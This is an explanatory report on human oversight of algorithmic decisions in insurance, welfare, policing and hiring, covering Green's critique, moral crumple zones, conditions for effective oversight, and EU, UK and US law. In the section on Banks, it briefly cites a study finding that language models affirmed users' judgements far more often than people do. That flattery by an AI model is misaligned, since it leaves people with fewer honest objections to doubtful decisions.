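American insurance appeals show how large the distortion can be. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the algorithm has an error rate of about 90%, because patients who appeal its refusals win about that often. But patients appeal fewer than 10% of refusals in Medicare Advantage as a whole, and they and their doctors presumably pick the cases they expect to win. Federal auditors instead sampled requests that insurers had refused in 2019, whether or not the patient had appealed, and found that 13% met Medicare's rules, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

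The two figures can both be right. If patients appeal against 100 of 1,000 refusals and win 90 of those appeals, and 40 of the other 900 refusals were also wrong, then 130 refusals were wrong, or 13%. The auditors' figure covers many insurers and refusals of every origin, so it does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict. That would require the same kind of audit for nH Predict, with a random sample of cases reviewed by people who have no stake in the result. If the auditors had also sampled approvals, they would have caught mistaken ones, which patients have no reason to report.

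## Who is accountable, and what the law requires of human review

The Royal Commission on Robodebt held senior officials responsible after the harm had occurred. Lawmakers trying to prevent such harm usually rely on the person who receives the recommendation. Of the 41 policy documents that Green surveyed, 20 restrict fully automated decisions. All 20 are laws or bills, and many follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Twelve of the 20 let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Another 14 documents stress that staff must be free to reject a recommendation, and ten of those concern American risk scores, including Allegheny County's.

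The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's output.

### Why Green distrusts these policies

An organisation can easily get round a ban on fully automated decisions by appointing someone to approve every decision. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and are able to wait for the result. But Green mainly objects that human review seldom works even when an organisation takes it seriously. For example, police in London who monitored a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

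Some of the policies also make demands that nobody could meet. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Courts have no reason to buy a score that judges may use only to support what they would have decided anyway.

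European and British regulators have warned in guidance that they may treat a system's decisions as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with it too often. But frequent agreement doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless. If a system were right 99 times in 100, a careful reviewer would reject only about one recommendation in 100. The Polish counsellors rejected roughly the same share, for quite different reasons.

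Green also argues that these policies protect the people who choose the systems. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said on television that the detective and a commanding officer had since been disciplined. He had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His department had adopted it even though many residents opposed it and such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but he thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible.

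The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an accident in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them little chance to practise flying by hand at that height.

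Investigators in Australia and the Netherlands found fault mainly with senior officials and the rules they had made, rather than with operators. In Detroit, the department gave its own account of events, whereas Australia's Royal Commission could demand documents and question ministers. An operator is probably most at risk of being blamed for failures she had little control over when her employer investigates itself.

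### Making agencies prove their case first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before using it. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most of the decisions. In mixed cases, people should still decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

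The agency would first run those experiments with ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. It would also have to plan how to monitor overrides after launch, for instance by checking them for racial disparities.

The public, or a body answerable to it, would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on a new system's uses and effects, discuss it at an open meeting, and get the city council's approval.

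Evidence newer than the research Green had in 2022 weakens the case for his pessimism about operators but strengthens his argument for testing. The Colorado trial and McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game both found that people did better with a system's help. Neither result shows that having a person present is enough, because the county had prepared its staff carefully and McLaughlin and Spiess had designed the recommendations around people's likely mistakes. In both cases, researchers then measured whether the approach had worked.

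His tests could still miss some of the worst problems. Volunteers in an experiment have no manager, so a trial would not have revealed the length-of-stay target that naviHealth's managers reportedly set. An approval would therefore have to cover targets and override rules as well as the algorithm, and lapse if the agency changed any of them.

The approving body also knows only what the agency tells it. According to the Royal Commission, the Australian Cabinet had this problem with Robodebt. Publishing the report would help, because outside lawyers and statisticians could find errors that councillors would miss. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge.

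### Why operators should still answer for some decisions

Operators can still be to blame. Allegheny's screeners caught some errors in the faulty scores they were given, and the more successful judges in Angelova's study used facts the algorithm lacked. People may also check less if they know nobody will ask them about it, though the accountability experiments with students and pilots gave mixed results.

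An operator's own choices can also make a decision worse. Judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same recommendation. If the state alone were accountable for these sentences, nobody would ask the judges to explain them.

Operators' sense of responsibility appears to depend on how much choice they have. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had one. They may have been right or making excuses. Either way, an organisation that gives its reviewers no real choice should not expect them to feel responsible for the results.

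Green thinks operators have too little power to deserve the blame they get. Tschiatschek and colleagues have almost the opposite worry, that operators act as political and ethical decision-makers and so have more power than anyone acknowledges. A caseworker who regularly gives course places to young men instead of older women is setting employment policy, although she is unelected and no minister approved her priorities.

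The same operator can have both problems. She cannot change the model, the budget or the deadline, but across a thousand cases her preferences have a large effect on who gets help. The organisation has to act first, because it cannot fairly hold her to priorities it never told her. Once it has stated them, it can ask her to explain a pattern of decisions that departs from them. The report that Green wants agencies to publish would be a good place to state those priorities, because the public could then object to them before any caseworker had to apply them.

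### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, argues that a person overseeing a system can reliably reduce its risks only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
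- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene, and which of the possible results is most desirable.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. If a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, it fails this condition.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. They sum this up as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, an organisation that blames an operator is also claiming that it gave her the power, knowledge and working conditions to prevent the harm. If it did not give her these, it was wrong to tell the public that she was a safeguard.

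The conditions distinguish cases that look alike from outside. Poland's counsellors had little practical power to change a profile, and the Dutch reviewers did not know why the model had selected a file. Colleen Taylor, who warned about Robodebt, knew what was wrong and wanted to stop it, but lacked the power to do so. Her intentions were fitting even though they conflicted with her employer's plans, because Sterz and colleagues define the overseer's aim as reducing risk rather than obeying instructions.

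Sterz and colleagues' definition of epistemic access is also broader than most official ideas of transparency, because it covers the organisation's priorities as well as the workings of the system. Their conditions are harder to apply when someone only partly meets them. An operator with 12 minutes per family has some knowledge and some control, but they require "sufficient" amounts of each and don't say how much that is.

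### Spreading the work beyond one person

No operator can meet every condition alone, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital that uses software to read scans, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting a wrong report on one patient. A system designer provides what the paper calls systemic oversight by watching for declining accuracy over many patients and retraining the software if necessary. A compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce regulations and contracts.

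This division gives somebody responsibility for the overall pattern of decisions, which neither the screeners in Allegheny nor the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see. Gaube and colleagues also insist that an organisation must deliberately assign oversight to named people, train them and give them resources. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a better measure than the override rate. Their framework is a plan that needs testing, and they warn that a badly designed one can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

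More layers also give people more chances to blame one another. The radiologist may assume that the designer has noticed the decline in accuracy, while the designer waits for radiologists to complain. Someone needs to be responsible for passing on such complaints and answering them. No one did this for the university tutors who commented on an AI assistant for two months without effect.

In the opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends mainly on relationships between people. Professionals develop their judgement by talking to colleagues, working with developers, and dealing with the people their decisions affect. Banks worries that a confident score or a well-written answer makes staff less likely to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. An operator who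 takes a doubtful case to a chatbot instead of a colleague may therefore hear fewer objections.

The tutors' habit of sharing difficult conversations and the regular case meetings at the Wisconsin agency offer some support for this. But caseworkers there also taught one another to edit assessment scores. Close colleagues can spread bad practices as easily as good ones, so close relationships don't replace records that someone outside the team can check.

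### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, but organisations that rely on these must still protect the person's rights. The organisation that controls the data is responsible for complying. The article doesn't specify what a human reviewer must know or how much time she should have. Regulators' guidance adds that she needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

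In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, and the company has appealed.

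The EU's Court of Justice gave the most important ruling for operators in December 2023, against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

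The court wanted to close a legal gap. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the customer would have had to ask the lender about the score, and lenders generally do not know how agencies calculate it. The American bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were in much the same position. The ruling puts part of the duty on the company that has the information. It also prevents a lender from avoiding Article 22 just by having an employee confirm what the score implies.

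The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as their use. It classes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. For these systems, Article 13 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to supply instructions that let the deploying organisation interpret the output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

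These articles come closest to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. They sensibly require the vendor to explain the system and the employer to appoint someone who can act on the explanation. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum and does not prohibit targets that make checking impossible. It also does not require the employer to tell overseers which mistakes it considers worse. A 2026 amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems with uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

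National data protection authorities may have more effect before then. They have chosen automated recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. It would make sense to start with recruiters who can reject a candidate with a click but seldom have any reason to disagree with the software.

### British law and the call to change it

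The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether there is such involvement must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Mills & Reeve describe the Act as more permissive than EU law because companies can make automated decisions on the basis of their "legitimate interests". Companies must still inform people, let them contest the decision, and provide a human review.

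The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers who are recruiting must involve a person in the decision about every candidate, not only those with high scores. It is also not enough for managers to help configure the model. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a manager reads only the top 50 applications. She may have been meaningfully involved in those 50 decisions, but the software has rejected the other 950 applicants on its own.

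Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the safeguards are too weak. In its September 2026 report, quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee says the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Even an informed and independent reviewer may have to accept most of what the system recommends if she has 50 files on her desk.

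The committee also wants to move responsibility towards developers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) objects that large technology companies can pass liability on to customers who are less able to identify risks. This is a reasonable concern when a small council buys a system it cannot inspect. Moving responsibility towards developers would have made less difference to Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal, where the main faults lay in the governments' own rules and choices.

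The ICO disagreed that new legislation was needed, at least for privacy. It told the committee that the challenges were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government had two months to respond to the report. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

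### American law

The United States has a patchwork of state laws, some of which require very little. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* cites a 2025 Virginia law, HB 1642, which bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement. Virginia's judges already made their own sentencing decisions, so the law changes nothing for them.

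California's privacy rules specify what counts as human involvement in an automated decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, businesses must comply with the rules if they use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The rules do not cover public agencies, so a child protection hotline run by one would not have to comply.

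Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for approval on the ground that care is not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether an algorithm or a colleague. The law would not have helped the patients suing UnitedHealth, because federal law governs coverage under Medicare Advantage.

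| Law | Information for the reviewer | Time | Authority | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Not specified | Not specified | In guidance | Organisation controlling the data; sometimes the producer of a score |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | The system's purpose, accuracy and limits | "Support" only | Yes | Vendor and deploying organisation |
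| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Not specified | Implied by "meaningful" | Organisation controlling the data |
| California privacy rules | How to interpret the output; other relevant facts | Not specified | Yes | Business using the system |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Individual review of the case | Not specified | Yes | Insurer and its medical director |
| Virginia HB 1642 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Criminal justice decision-makers |

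None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. They cover at most three of the six information needs: the case, the system and the freedom to override. None requires an organisation to tell operators how to trade one goal against another, what the overall pattern of decisions looks like, or what happened after their earlier decisions.

The laws also create different incentives. Under the GDPR, the British Act and California's rules, meaningful human review exempts a decision from the special rules for automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to claim that its reviewers are well informed. If nobody tests that claim, the people affected may lose rights to notice or challenge. The AI Act and Arizona's law make review a duty, so an organisation gains nothing by exaggerating how much its reviewers contribute.

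### One wrong refusal

An invented case shows how to divide responsibility. A woman who has left a violent partner applies to a benefits agency for an emergency payment. A fraud model flags her because she has had three addresses in two months. Her file includes a letter from a women's refuge that explains the moves, but the operator refuses the payment without opening the letter.

An investigator finds that everyone involved made a mistake. The vendor's own tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people in temporary housing four times as often as others, but the vendor left this out of its instructions. The agency bought the model because of its overall accuracy and told staff to use their judgement, without saying how many wrongful refusals it would accept to stop one fraud. A manager gave each operator 50 flagged applications per seven-and-a-half-hour shift, which left nine minutes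 for each, although a full check takes 15. He also required operators to give written reasons for approving a flagged application but not for refusing one.

| Party | Failure | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Withheld a known weakness | Test results from before the sale, compared with the instructions |
| Organisation | Did not test the model with its staff or state its priorities | Purchase file, staff guidance and training material |
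| Manager | Set a target that ruled out full checks; made approval harder than refusal | Rotas, emails about targets, performance reviews and the decision form |
| Operator | Did not open the letter | Log of the documents she opened and how long she spent on the case |

The agency cannot tell from the log alone how much the operator was to blame. It could remove the woman's name and give the same file to 20 other operators under the same conditions. If 18 read the letter and approve the payment, the mistake was mostly the first operator's, and more training or discipline might be appropriate. If only three do so, most of the operator's colleagues would have made the same mistake, and punishing the operator would not protect the next applicant.

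To test the other causes, the agency might give 20 more operators 15 minutes for the file, and another 20 the usual nine minutes plus a warning about temporary housing. If 17 people in each group approve the payment, then the manager and the vendor could each probably have prevented the harm. Their shares of responsibility do not need to add up to 100%, and neither can excuse himself by blaming the other.

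If the operator had already told her manager in writing that she could not read all the letters, much of her responsibility would pass to him. If she had read the letter and refused because she distrusted women from refuges, the decision would be her own fault, and neither more time nor a better explanation of the model would have corrected it. The agency would still have to explain why nobody had noticed the pattern in her earlier refusals.

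If the model counted as high-risk, the AI Act would cover several of these failures once the postponed duties apply. The vendor's omission would come under Article 13, and the agency's failure to support its overseers under Article 26. The Act puts no separate duty on the manager or the operator, so the agency would answer to the regulator for both and deal with them as their employer.

The evidence needed to establish who is accountable may not last long enough. The Act generally requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs need not show which letters an operator opened or what her manager told her about the daily target. If the agency has kept no record of either, an investigator may find only a refusal with the operator's name on it.
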